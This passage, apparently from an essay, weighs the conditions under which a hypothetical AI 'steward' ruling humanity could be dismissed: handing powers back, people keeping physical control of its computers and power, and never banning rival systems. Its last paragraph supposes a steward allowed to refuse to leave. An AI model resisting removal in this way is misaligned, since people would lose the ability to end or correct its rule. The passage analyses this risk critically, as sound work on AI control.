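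People would also need a way to ask for their powers back. Newfoundland governed itself until 1934, when it was close to bankruptcy and its legislature agreed to hand power to a commission appointed by Britain. Britain promised to restore self-government once the island could support itself and its people asked for it. The economy recovered during the Second World War, but without an elected parliament, Newfoundlanders had no obvious way to ask. In 1946 Britain let them elect a convention to advise on their future. The convention voted against putting union with Canada on the ballot, but Britain put it there anyway, and union won narrowly in 1948. People could ask more easily if a steward left their parliaments in place, but someone other than the steward would still have to decide which options went on the ballot and whether the result counted.

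Humanity would also have to be able to manage without the steward. Engineers would need to know how to run whatever the steward ran, and scientists would need permission to study the dangers it guarded against. The steward could hand back one matter at a time, starting with one where mistakes were easier to correct. It could not be allowed to ban rival AI systems or tools that people might need to replace it, even though some would be dangerous. People would have to keep physical control of its computers and their power supply, since Namibia's experience suggests that a legal ruling alone would not remove the steward.

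The reason to insist on these conditions at the start is that the loss may be hard to reverse. Writing about a public health emergency, Laborde distinguished between suspending people's freedom to do certain things and eroding their protection against unchecked power, a loss that "is not so easily reversed". A government can lift a curfew in a day, but rebuilding courts and parliaments that can stand up to it takes much longer, and people under a steward might no longer have the means to do so.

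A steward that met all these conditions would hardly dominate anyone. People could end its rule on a date they had set, or sooner, so there would be much less to justify. But they might dismiss it too early, perhaps a year before someone made a virus that it would have stopped. Ruling that out would require letting the steward refuse to leave, and then its rule would be temporary only if it chose to go.
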